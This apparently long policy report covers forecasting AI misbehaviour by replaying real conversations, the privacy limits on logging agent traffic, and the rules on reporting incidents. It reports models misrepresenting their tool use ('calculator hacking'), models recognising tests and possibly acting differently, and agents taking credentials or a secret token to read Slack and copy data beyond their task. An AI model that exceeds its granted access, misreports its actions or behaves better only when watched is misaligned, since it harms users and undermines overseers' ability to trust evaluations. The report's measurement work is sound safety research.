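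Simulation gave the better forecast in six of the nine categories. A statistical test of the overall difference gave a p-value of 0.047, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, but Williams and colleagues don't treat this as confirmation. They registered their forecasts in March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out, then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts in April, before looking at the real rates. After seeing those rates, they found an error in the estimates from Challenging Prompts, the rival method. Correcting it made that method look better and reduced the number of categories where simulation did better from eight to six.

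### No overall gain over the previous rate

A developer could also assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one. This takes no work, and simulation was no more accurate overall. For GPT-5.4, simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

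| Category | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser tool to do sums while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast for this behavior was too low by a factor of 21, while assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of only about three. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how much anyone can rely on the method for now.

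The overall result depends heavily on a few categories, because the scoring rule gives common behaviours more influence. Simulation would have won on average if the fabricated facts category were excluded, and that category also has one of the less reliable graders, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). But it would be wrong to exclude simulation's worst forecast and keep its best, which was for lying about tools. Simulation would have lost by more without that category.

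Simulation was more accurate than the previous rate in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where a new estimate was most needed, but in only three of the nine that changed less. Developers don't know in advance which categories will change that much, so they can't simply use simulation for those and the previous rate for the rest.

OpenAI's summary of the results, in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), is more favourable. It gives a median error of 1.5 times across the forecasts, so half were at least that close. Forecasts and real rates were also strongly correlated (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). However, the categories range from about one to several hundred cases per 100,000, so any method that can distinguish common behaviours from rare ones will produce a high correlation.

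### Finding new kinds of failure

Assuming that a new model will misbehave as often as the old one can't reveal a behaviour the old model didn't have. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found it when they later ran their audit on a simulation of that release. The audit didn't need a test written for the behaviour or an earlier example of it in the conversations. If the audit had existed at the time, OpenAI would have known about the problem before launch.

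For GPT-5.4, the audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of misaligned behaviour. The researchers assumed the audit would detect any behaviour that occurred at least ten times. If so, any new behaviour probably had a rate below about 0.003%, or one in 35,000. They have little evidence for this assumption, because they could test the audit on only one new behaviour, calculator hacking, which was fairly common.

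Rarer failures need other methods. OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure anything that happens in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. At the boiler company, where a session has ten turns, that limit is one session in 20,000. A leak of the whole customer database would almost certainly be too rare to appear in the replayed conversations.

### Environment error and prefix error

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real product, or because users have different conversations with the new model. Williams and colleagues call the first environment error and the second prefix error. To separate them, they waited until GPT-5.4 was in use and then replayed it on its own conversations. This gave three rates to compare:

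forecast / real rate = (forecast / replay on own conversations) × (replay on own conversations / real rate)

The first factor on the right reflects the change in prefixes, because both of its rates use the same model and simulated environment. The second reflects the change in environment, because both of its rates use the same model and source of conversations.

Suppose the forecast is 10 cases per 100,000, the replay on the new model's own conversations gives 15, and the real rate is 45. The prefix error is a factor of 1.5 (15/10), the environment error is a factor of 3 (45/15), and the full error is a factor of 4.5 (45/10). If the real rate were 10, the forecast would be right, but only because the two errors cancelled out.

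For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the software generated replies differently from the live product, a problem they have since fixed. This is encouraging because developers have more control over their software than over changes in user behavior.

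But conversations change over time. In most categories, the rate varied more from week to week under a single model than between successive models. Updates to ChatGPT's standing instructions could explain some of that variation. Williams and colleagues drew prefixes from a long period to get a wide range of conversations, but now think the most recent weeks might work better. A bigger change, such as giving the boiler company's agent access to the payroll system, would lead to requests that no past conversation contains.

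### Whether a model can tell it is in a test

Models sometimes recognise a test and behave differently, which would make a forecast misleading. Williams and colleagues looked for signs of this in GPT-5.2. A separate copy of the model read each conversation and judged whether it was real use or a test. Monitors also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for "metagaming", or reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the work.

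| Source of conversations | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding tasks) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

The detector labeled about 99% or more of every traditional evaluation as a test. It seems to have relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

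A model can recognise a test when asked without thinking about it during the task. The detector identified every SWE-Bench task as a test, but GPT-5.2's reasoning on those tasks never mentioned an alignment test. The 26.80% rate for scheming tests averages very different results from 15 datasets. One dataset, which supplied more than half of the samples, had a rate of about 44%, while eight had a rate of zero.

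Simulation has a clear advantage over invented scenarios here, but perhaps not over Challenging Prompts, which this comparison didn't include. OpenAI notes that tests drawn from real traffic don't have the same problem as invented scenarios. Simulation's advantage over those tests is that it uses randomly selected conversations.

### Agents and simulated tools

Replaying an agent is harder than replaying a chat because the agent's actions depend on files, databases and services that have changed since the original session. The candidate model also can't use the live systems, because it could commit a real violation during the test, such as emailing a customer's health note to a landlord.

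OpenAI's solution is to have another language model simulate the tools. When the candidate runs a command or opens a file, the simulator writes the response. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI staff, chosen at random from those for which they had a complete copy of the code. GPT-5.4 had done the original work, and GPT-5.5 redid the last turn of each session.

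The simulator had access to the original session, so repeating a command from it gave the same result. It could run commands in an isolated copy of the code as it was at the time of that session. It could also look up how tools had responded in other sessions, and it had read-only access to some network services.

To measure realism, a judge based on GPT-5.4 read the original last turn and the simulated one, in random order, and had to pick the real one. When the simulator had no help, the judge picked the simulated turn 11.6% of the time. With all four kinds of help, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

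A result near 50% could mean that the simulation is realistic or that the judge is poor. Williams and colleagues tried to guard against a poor judge by improving its instructions, as well as the simulator's, over eight rounds. They also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own sessions, and the rates of misaligned behaviour roughly matched those in the real traffic. The replay is the more useful check for forecasting, because a judge can notice small oddities in a simulation that don't affect whether the agent breaks a rule.

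Later models seem harder to convince that a simulated session is real. With GPT-6 Astra, the simulated turn fooled a GPT-5.6 Sol judge 42.6% of the time. In its system card, OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of simulated sessions, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. The original sessions came from a mix of models, so the gap between simulated and original traffic doesn't measure the simulator's flaws alone. But if Astra behaved better when it suspected a test, the forecast for it would be too low.

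OpenAI checked this by removing every task in which either model's reasoning showed such awareness. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer across all tasks. Awareness is therefore less likely to explain the difference, although the check only finds suspicions that a model writes down.

### Forecasts in system cards

OpenAI has included simulated rates in several system cards. For GPT-5.5, it estimated rates of disallowed content by regenerating replies in recent GPT-5.4 conversations. It later described its estimates for both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 as experimental.

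The July 2026 GPT-5.6 card gives forecasts for ChatGPT, such as 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 replies. To predict changes, OpenAI compared a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol with one of GPT-5.5, so that flaws common to both simulations would tend to cancel out. It forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. OpenAI also replayed GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own traffic and reported a median environment error of 1.2 times for disallowed content and 1.5 times for misaligned behaviour.

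The same card should have said how accurate the GPT-5.5 forecasts had been, but OpenAI had since changed the simulation too much to compare them fairly with the real rates. Freezing the graders for one release was therefore not enough. To check a forecast after changing the simulation, a developer also needs to keep the old version or rerun the forecast with the new one.

The cards' results for coding agents are more relevant to data policy. OpenAI's monitor rates the severity of misaligned actions from 0 to 4, and level 3 includes uploading code, credentials or personal data to an unapproved service. Simulation predicted more level 3 actions from GPT-5.6 Sol than from GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw a similar increase when its staff used Sol. In one real session, when a job couldn't read its cloud files, Sol searched hidden folders for saved credentials and copied them to another machine. The user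 had only asked it to keep the job running.

The Astra card has the most detailed forecast for agents. Across the same 54,218 replayed tasks, Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above (0.063%) and Sol received 73. Flags at levels 1 and 2 also fell, from 19.46% of tasks with Sol to 13.62% with Astra. The decrease included flags for sending data out, but a single overall rate would hide an increase in flags for searching for credentials.

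One of Astra's level 3 flags looks like a clear case of unauthorised access. A user had asked Astra to find out why some notifications were arriving twice. Astra took a secret token from a running service's settings and used it to read messages on Slack, a workplace chat program, without asking.

Astra's flag rate has a 95% interval of about 0.04% to 0.09% because it is based on only 34 flags. False alarms could matter more than this sampling uncertainty, since a monitor that wrongly flagged one harmless task in 2,000 would produce about 27 flags in a set this size. The comparison with Sol is more reliable than the rate itself if the monitor makes mistakes equally often with both models. OpenAI warns that the results apply to its own staff's work and don't directly measure risk among customers.

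### A public substitute

Because outside researchers can't replay private conversations, Williams and colleagues repeated their study with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, whose contributors used ChatGPT for free in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to have their conversations published. The average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat replay correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate in a category 63.9% of the time, versus 50% for guessing.

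Sheahan and Carroll found that WildChat could reveal faults that didn't exist when people wrote the messages. GPT-5.1 used its browser as a calculator about as often in replies to WildChat messages as in real use. They also replayed 10,000 of the conversations with 15 models from four companies, which no company could do with its competitors' private data. The resulting ranking of the models was very close to one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios. However, the judge was an OpenAI model and may have favoured OpenAI's models.

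Errors were about 37 times as large in six categories of agent-related behaviour, including lying about tools and misreporting finished work, as in the other categories. A few extreme misses may account for much of this gap, because the same article gives an average error of only about 3.6 times across all misalignment categories. About two-thirds of the conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

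Even that comparison used ChatGPT traffic as the standard. Nobody has compared WildChat with the traffic of an office agent, which would differ from it far more. The chatbot in WildChat had no access to shared drives or colleagues' mailboxes, so the conversations contain almost no opportunities for the violations a data protection officer worries about. Sheahan and Carroll call for public collections of agent sessions, checked against private data in the same way.

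### What a version for data policies would need

A deployer is better placed than a provider to run such a simulation, because it has the rules and the records. To test whether a new model will disclose more private notes than its current one, the boiler company would start, as OpenAI does, with a random sample of past requests. It would also need a copy of the drive as it was at the time of each request, including permissions and sensitivity labels. In Wu and Gong's example, sharing the onboarding folder broke a policy only while the headcount plan was in it, so replaying last week's request with this week's folder could give the wrong answer.

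The tool simulator would also need the real contents of files that the old agent never opened. If the new agent opens a different customer's record and the simulator fills it with harmless details, the agent has nothing sensitive to disclose and the forecast will be too low. It will be too high if the simulator puts a health note in every record. The original session doesn't help here, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge, because it is most useful when the new model acts much like the old one.

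Read-only access isn't enough either. It stops a simulator from sending or deleting anything, but opening a personnel file can itself break a policy. The company could replace the names and details in the copy with invented ones of the same kind. It should keep the labels, because the graders would need them, along with the permissions and rules in force that day.

Replaying one turn may also not be enough. Williams and colleagues found no clear benefit from simulating several turns, but they studied chat. In a case like Wu and Gong's emailed summary, a replay that starts just before the email keeps the old agent's decision about what to read. The company could replay some sessions from the first request, with a model playing the employee, and see whether the rate differs.

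Before trusting the forecast, the company should replay its current agent and compare the result with the audit log. Its earlier review of the log and emails found 30 disclosures in 30,000 sessions. Suppose a replay of those sessions produces 20 disclosures with the current model and 10 with the new one. The simulation seems to miss a third of disclosures. If it misses the same share for both models, then

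forecast = 30 × 10 / 20 = 15 disclosures a month

This adjustment assumes that the simulation's errors affect both models equally, which may not be true. Applying it to the 27 disallowed-content forecasts that Williams and colleagues published lowers the median error only from a factor of about 1.6 to 1.4, and makes nearly half the forecasts less accurate. The company could give both 10 and 15 as plausible forecasts. The small counts also add uncertainty, since a 95% interval around ten events runs from about five to 18.

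The company could save money by replaying mainly the 1,500 sessions in which the old agent opened a private note and then emailed the customer. But the new agent might open notes that the old one didn't, so the company would also have to replay some of the other 28,500 sessions and give each of those more weight in the estimate, to make up for sampling them less often.

The replay finds only attempted violations, since no simulated email reaches anyone. To forecast completed violations, the company would run each attempt through the safeguards it plans to use and count the attempts that get through. This forecast would cover accidents and the attacks already in last month's traffic, but not attacks designed for the new model after its release.

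## What privacy rules keep out of the data

A reviewer has to read an office agent's email to find out that it told a landlord about his tenant's illness, and then one more person knows about the illness. A log that contains the email is also another copy that can leak. According to Anthropic, Claude Code saves session transcripts in plain text on the user's computer for 30 days by default. Someone who broke into a developer's laptop could read whatever the agent had read. Laws, contracts and users' choices limit such logging, and reviewers can see much less of some kinds of traffic than others.

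### Legal limits

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation allows an organisation to process only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, a rule called data minimisation. To count emails sent to the wrong person, the boiler company could probably justify logging the recipient and sensitivity label of every email, and the full text of a random sample. Keeping the text of every conversation for years would be harder to justify.

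Purpose limitation applies to the log too. If the company collects the log for security, it can't freely use the log to judge how fast the booking clerk works. Under the regulation, however, statistical use counts as compatible with the original purpose if the organisation applies safeguards, such as replacing names with codes, and doesn't use the results to make decisions about particular people. A monthly violation rate could qualify, but a list of the clerks whose sessions contained violations probably wouldn't.

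An agent's log also records what employees asked for and when, so rules on workplace monitoring apply. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), an employer had read a worker's private messages on a work account and dismissed him. The European Court of Human Rights found that Romania had failed to protect the worker's privacy, partly because its courts hadn't established whether the employer had warned him in advance that it might read his messages. In Germany, a works council, which represents employees, has a say in whether an employer may introduce technology that can monitor staff.

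### What providers keep

Contracts such as zero-retention agreements can keep prompts and responses out of a provider's records altogether. The table lists the main arrangements described in Anthropic's *API and data retention*.

| Traffic | What Anthropic keeps |
|---|---|
| API, most models | Prompts and responses for 30 days at most |
| API, most capable models (Fable 5, Mythos 5 and their successors) | Prompts and responses for 30 days |
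| Customers with zero retention | No prompts or responses |
| Agents that Anthropic hosts | Transcripts, until the customer deletes them |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with zero retention | No prompts or responses; monitoring data goes to the customer's own storage |

Two Anthropic pages describe the default for most models differently. The one above states that Anthropic keeps no conversation content, while *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives a limit of 30 days. Whatever the arrangement, Anthropic may keep for up to two years any content that its safety systems flag. Anthropic also says it keeps the results of its safety classifiers for zero-retention customers, so it could count some kinds of flags without having the text.

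The boiler company's agent runs on the company's own software, so it could qualify for zero retention. Some features it might use would not qualify, including code execution, file storage and Anthropic's connector to outside tools. If the company instead used one of the most capable models through Amazon's cloud service, the retained data would stay with Amazon.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises zero retention to eligible API customers, except for images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's 30-day rule. The contrast is now smaller because, under Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible customers can use Fable models with zero retention for their internal business applications until Enterprise Frontier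 Safeguards is ready for them.

Anthropic keeps a consumer's Claude Code data for five years if the consumer lets the company use it to improve models, and for 30 days otherwise. A study looking back over a year would therefore include few people who had refused.

Deletion schedules can also leave a biased archive. Suppose a provider had a million sessions in a month and flagged 1% of them. Six months later, it may still have the 10,000 flagged sessions but none of the other 990,000, so nobody can estimate how many violations the flagging missed. To avoid this, the provider has to grade a random sample of unflagged sessions before it deletes them. It can keep the grades after deleting the text.

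### Bounds for traffic nobody can see

The missing traffic includes much of the work in which agents handle confidential data. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), a study of how people use Claude, excluded business customers. Williams and colleagues left out ChatGPT Enterprise and API traffic. Anthropic's study of nearly a million tool calls covered API customers but couldn't follow their sessions.

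The violation rate in hidden business sessions could be higher or lower than in visible consumer sessions. If business sessions involve restricted files ten times as often, and the agent is equally likely to mishandle each file, the rate would be about ten times as high. But businesses may limit what the agent can open and whom it can email, which could make the rate lower.

An analyst who can't measure the hidden rate can still calculate a range for the overall one. Let v be the visible share of sessions, r the violation rate in those sessions, and h the rate in the hidden ones. Then

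overall rate = v × r + (1 − v) × h

Suppose that 60% of sessions are visible and have 2 violations per 10,000 sessions, and that the hidden rate is between zero and ten times as high. The lowest and highest overall rates are

0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2 per 10,000

0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 20 = 9.2 per 10,000

Reading more visible sessions would make the estimate of the visible rate more precise but wouldn't narrow this range, which comes entirely from the 40% of sessions that are hidden. The upper limit also depends on the assumption that the hidden rate is at most ten times the visible one. Without that assumption, every hidden session could contain a violation, and the overall rate could be as high as 40%.

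The range can also hide whether an agent has improved. If a new model halves the visible rate to 1 per 10,000, the same assumptions give an overall rate of 0.6 to 4.6 per 10,000. This overlaps with the old range, so the overall rate could have risen.

Even partial access to the hidden traffic narrows the range. Suppose that business customers with half of the hidden sessions agree to grade them and find 6 violations per 10,000. The visible and newly graded sessions contribute 0.6 × 2 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.4 to the overall rate. The remaining 20% contribute between 0 and 4, so the range becomes 2.4 to 6.4. This calculation doesn't assume that the volunteers resemble the customers who refused, which matters because companies with well-run systems may be more willing to volunteer.

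### Clio and the loss of rare events

Providers have developed ways to study conversations without having employees read them. One is Clio, which Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights. A Claude model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what task the user wanted done, while leaving out private details. The system converts the answers to lists of numbers that represent their meaning, groups similar answers into clusters, and drops clusters with too few conversations or accounts. A model then writes a title and summary for each remaining cluster, and another check removes any summary that contains private information.

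Clio is cheap and fairly accurate for common topics. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations would cost about $49. In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the correct broad category. But they warn that it isn't useful for identifying rare patterns, such as a single case of extreme misuse.

The minimum cluster size is one reason Clio can miss rare violations. Suppose a study covers 250,000 conversations and drops clusters of fewer than 50. If one conversation in 10,000 contains a violation, the sample has about 25, too few for a cluster even if Clio groups them all together. Clio would probably group conversations by task instead, so the email about the tenant's illness would join thousands of harmless ones in a cluster about booking repairs.

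An analyst could avoid the clustering problem by asking a fixed question, such as whether the agent sent health information to someone outside the company, and counting the yes answers. However, Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains that its tool also suppresses small groups in such counts. Readers can sometimes work out a suppressed count by subtraction. If 70 of 100 conversations showed low frustration and 29 showed medium, the remaining one showed high frustration.

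The wording of the question can also lead the model to report violations that never happened. If a question requires the model to name a problem in every conversation, the model will name one, however minor. Anthropic recommends adding an option such as "nothing notable". It also warns that the tool's summaries sometimes give the worst interpretation of what happened.

Researchers would normally catch such errors by reading some of the conversations, but Clio is designed to prevent that. This is a serious problem for estimating violation rates, because correcting for faulty graders requires human labels from real traffic. Testing the questions on public chats is a poor substitute. In a pilot that Anthropic (2026) ran, outside researchers tested questions on public chats from WildChat, but some that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic.

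For safety investigations, Anthropic turns off the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and lets a small number of authorised employees trace results to individual accounts. The staff who can look for rare events therefore see far more than outside researchers do.

Clio's protections also have no mathematical guarantee. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed in *CLIOPATRA* that an attacker could extract medical details from up to 65% of the invented chats targeted in a local copy of the system. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical against the real system, a judgement that Annamalai and colleagues dispute.

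### Adding noise to counts

Differential privacy provides a guarantee by adding random noise to published results. Take any two datasets, x and x′, that differ by one conversation, and any set E of results that an analysis M might publish. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give the standard definition:

Pr[M(x) in E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) in E] + δ

Epsilon (ε) limits how much one conversation can change the chance of any result, and delta (δ) is a small allowance for exceptions, often set to zero. If δ is zero and ε is 1, including the tenant's conversation can make a result at most 2.7 times as likely. If ε is 0.1, the limit is 1.11 times, which protects her better but requires more noise.

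A common way to protect a count is to add noise from the Laplace distribution, a symmetric curve with a sharp peak at zero. The chance that the noise exceeds t in either direction is e^(−εt). Setting this to 5% gives t ≈ 3/ε, so 95% of published counts fall within 3 of the true count when ε is 1, and within 30 when ε is 0.1.

| True number of violations | Published count, epsilon 1 | Published count, epsilon 0.1 |
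|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 to 8 | −25 to 35 |
| 500 | 497 to 503 | 470 to 530 |

When the true count is 5, privacy noise at an epsilon of 1 adds less uncertainty than chance already does, since five observed violations have a 95% interval of about 1.6 to 11.7. At an epsilon of 0.1, the published count is nearly useless, because it has a 30% chance of being negative, and a company with no violations would have the same chance of publishing 5 or more.

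The noise doesn't grow with the amount of traffic, so a provider can publish a total across thousands of customers with little loss of accuracy. The noise matters more when the provider breaks the total down by industry, type of violation or month, because many of the counts become small. Each new count from the same conversations also weakens the privacy guarantee. Ten counts with an epsilon of 0.1 each have a combined epsilon of 1.

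Liu and colleagues built Urania, a Google system similar to Clio, around this guarantee. Urania adds noise when choosing cluster centres, then adds noise to the cluster sizes and skips clusters that appear too small. A model picks keywords for sampled conversations from a fixed list, and Urania adds noise to the keyword counts. Another model writes each summary from the most frequent keywords alone. Because this model isn't given the conversations, it can't reveal a tenant's name. But if the list has no suitable keyword for a new kind of violation, the summary can't describe it.

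Google used Urania to study 2.1 million conversations in which people made or edited images with Gemini (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026, *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses...*). The published statistics had a combined epsilon of at most 0.04. The researchers could describe hundreds of common uses but excluded clusters of fewer than 50 conversations, and the added noise prevented precise comparisons of how people worded their requests.

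Their guarantee protects single conversations, which may not be enough to protect a person. If the boiler company's staff mentioned the same tenant in 40 conversations, the epsilon for all of them together could be as high as 40 × 0.04 = 1.6. To protect its customers, a company would have to limit how much each customer could contribute to a count, even across conversations held by different employees.

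### Counting where the data are

A customer such as the boiler company could also run a grader on its own servers and send the provider only the numbers of sessions and violations. The grader could use the company's permissions and sensitivity labels, which the provider doesn't have.

Anthropic and OpenAI are developing some of the necessary software. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that can keep monitoring data in a customer's own cloud storage, analyse it automatically and send alerts to the customer's staff. OpenAI's similar system, Private Safety Processing, sends OpenAI only the category and severity of an alert. Both systems screen mainly for serious misuse, such as cyberattacks, so customers would need to add a grader for data policy violations and report how many sessions it checked.

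The designs are new, and outsiders may struggle to check them. When OpenAI announced its system in August 2026, The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out that outsiders could not test the system's central claim until OpenAI published the technical details, which it had promised for September. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, by OpenAI's Sai Deep Tetali, lists software updates and appeals among the remaining challenges for this kind of system.

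A company may not want to show its provider even a count of its violations. If 1,000 companies each added noise with an epsilon of 1 before reporting their counts, the total would typically be off by about 45. If a trusted system instead summed the true counts and added noise once, the total would typically be off by 1.4.

Secure aggregation lets companies add up their counts without trusting anyone to see them. Suppose three companies have 2, 0 and 3 violations. The first two agree on a secret random number, 41, which one adds and the other subtracts. The second and third do the same with 17. They report

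2 + 41 = 43

0 − 41 + 17 = −24

3 − 17 = −14

Each report reveals nothing by itself, but the three add up to 5, the true total. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025) warn in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* that such schemes are vulnerable to fake participants. If the provider controlled two of the three companies, it could subtract their counts from the total and learn the third. Some systems therefore also have each participant add a little noise.

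Cheu and colleagues describe a different method that Google already uses. Users' devices encrypt their data and upload them to secure hardware, where even the operator can't read them. A separate service, also in secure hardware, releases the decryption keys only to approved programs listed in a public record. A language model can read each upload inside the hardware, but only differentially private totals leave it. The method still requires trust in the hardware's manufacturer, and it doesn't yet prevent leaks through clues such as the length of the encrypted data.

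A provider could run a violation grader in such hardware, but its staff couldn't read the flagged sessions to check whether the grader was right. They could measure the grader's sensitivity by sending in invented sessions with known violations. Its false-positive rate on real sessions would be harder to measure, and that rate matters more than sensitivity when violations are rare.

### Access for outside auditors

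Outside researchers have had some access to providers' data. In Anthropic's 2026 pilot, groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations. They received only summaries and percentages. By contract, Anthropic could review the results for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and details that might help people misuse Claude, but it couldn't block unwelcome findings. It removed or altered 1.8% to 3.3% of the clusters in each study.

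Anthropic also asked privacy specialists at Imperial College London to try to identify people from the results. In two weeks they identified no one, though they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic plans to raise its minimum cluster sizes substantially, which would improve privacy but make rare violations even harder to find.

The pilot included no Team, Enterprise or API customers, so it couldn't have measured violations in business traffic. Anthropic also found the pilot slow and expensive to run, mainly because of the privacy reviews.

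To check a violation rate, auditors would need to read some of the sessions. They could do this on the company's own systems and take away only totals. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes similar controls for its own staff: only a few approved reviewers can read retained conversations, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Under such controls, an auditor could read a random sample of sessions and publish an upper limit on the rate, even if the sample contained no violations. Customers would have to accept that a stranger might read about them, so a small random sample is easier to justify than access to everything.

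### How much to log

People who want less logging can point out that deleted data can't leak, and that the tenant never agreed to have her illness copied into an AI provider's records. Businesses that Anthropic consulted also objected that adding a company that stores their data means notifying customers and changing contracts. Many of them work under rules about who may see material such as legal advice.

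But deletion can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. If the boiler company keeps no record of the email, the tenant may never learn why her landlord knows she is ill, and the company won't know to fix its agent. There are other safeguards besides deletion. Anthropic's arrangement for US health data allows it to keep some records, protected by encryption, access controls and audit logs.

Anthropic argues for more logging because some attacks show up only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of variations of a prompt until one works, or spread a campaign over several accounts. A system that checks each request and then discards it could miss the pattern, so Anthropic keeps 30 days of data for its most capable models.

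That is a good reason to keep data for catching attackers, but estimating how often agents make mistakes requires much less data. A random sample of a few thousand sessions from all customers would give a better estimate of the overall rate than a complete record of consumer traffic, because the consumer record leaves the business rate unknown. The company could delete the text of the sampled sessions as soon as reviewers had labelled it.

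A small sample will probably miss the rarest violations. If the agent publicly posts the customer database in one session out of a million, a sample of 3,000 has only a 0.3% chance of including that session. The boiler company could catch such cases by logging how many customer records the agent opened and exported in each session, and keeping a session's text only if the agent exported more than 100.

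## What developers and regulators could publish

A company that knows its agent's violation rate rarely has to disclose it. Laws in Europe and the United States require companies to report certain incidents, but none of the main ones requires them to report the total number of sessions the incidents came from. Video and social media companies have published violation rates for years, and AI companies could adapt their methods.

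### What companies must report

The table shows the main duties as of December 2026.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours, where feasible | Data protection authority | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk AI system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority | Little effect before December 2027 |
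| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days | EU AI Office | In force |
| California, SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | A similar safety incident | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

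Only the GDPR duty covers everyday violations. GDPR.eu's *Art. 33 GDPR* requires the organisation responsible for the data to notify the authority of breaches, and any company that processes data for that organisation to tell it about them. Breaches include unauthorised disclosure of, or access to, personal data, according to *Article 33 notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority*. The boiler company would therefore probably have to report the email about the tenant's illness. If the agent opened the wrong customer's record and nobody saw it, the company would probably only have to log the case in its internal breach register. An agent that uses customers' phone numbers for a sales campaign may break the GDPR without causing a breach in this sense.

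The European Commission has proposed limiting notification to breaches likely to cause a high risk and extending the deadline to 96 hours. In July 2026 the proposal still had to go through the legislative process, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). If it passes, the number of notifications will probably fall even if agents commit as many violations as before.

The AI Act sets a higher threshold. It defines a serious incident as one that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or an infringement of laws that protect fundamental rights. *Article 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) gives the reporting rules for high-risk systems. Under amendments published on EUR-Lex in 2026, the rules that classify systems as high-risk apply from December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and from August 2028 for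 AI in regulated products. The amendments don't postpone Article 73, but it probably won't cover any systems until the classification rules take effect.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) would require reports only of infringements that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale", such as a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity. On a literal reading, the email to the landlord could also be a serious incident, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. The Commission rejects that reading, arguing that authorities would receive many reports that need no action. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed the guidance as a draft in August 2026.

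Article 55 uses the same definition but applies to model providers, which may never hear about one email. The reporting duty took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later (*Overview of the Code of Practice*, artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025). The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) gives signatories two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious incidents.

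Companies may not all apply the threshold the same way. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) describes a report that OpenAI filed after its agents took over a German wiki. Nobody died, no infrastructure failed, and the Commission didn't name the provision that required the report. Hennis points out that the code doesn't treat reporting as an admission of wrongdoing, which makes it easier to report a doubtful case. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue that OpenAI had to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but that the law may not cover future incidents. A company that files many reports may therefore be more cautious than its competitors rather than more dangerous.

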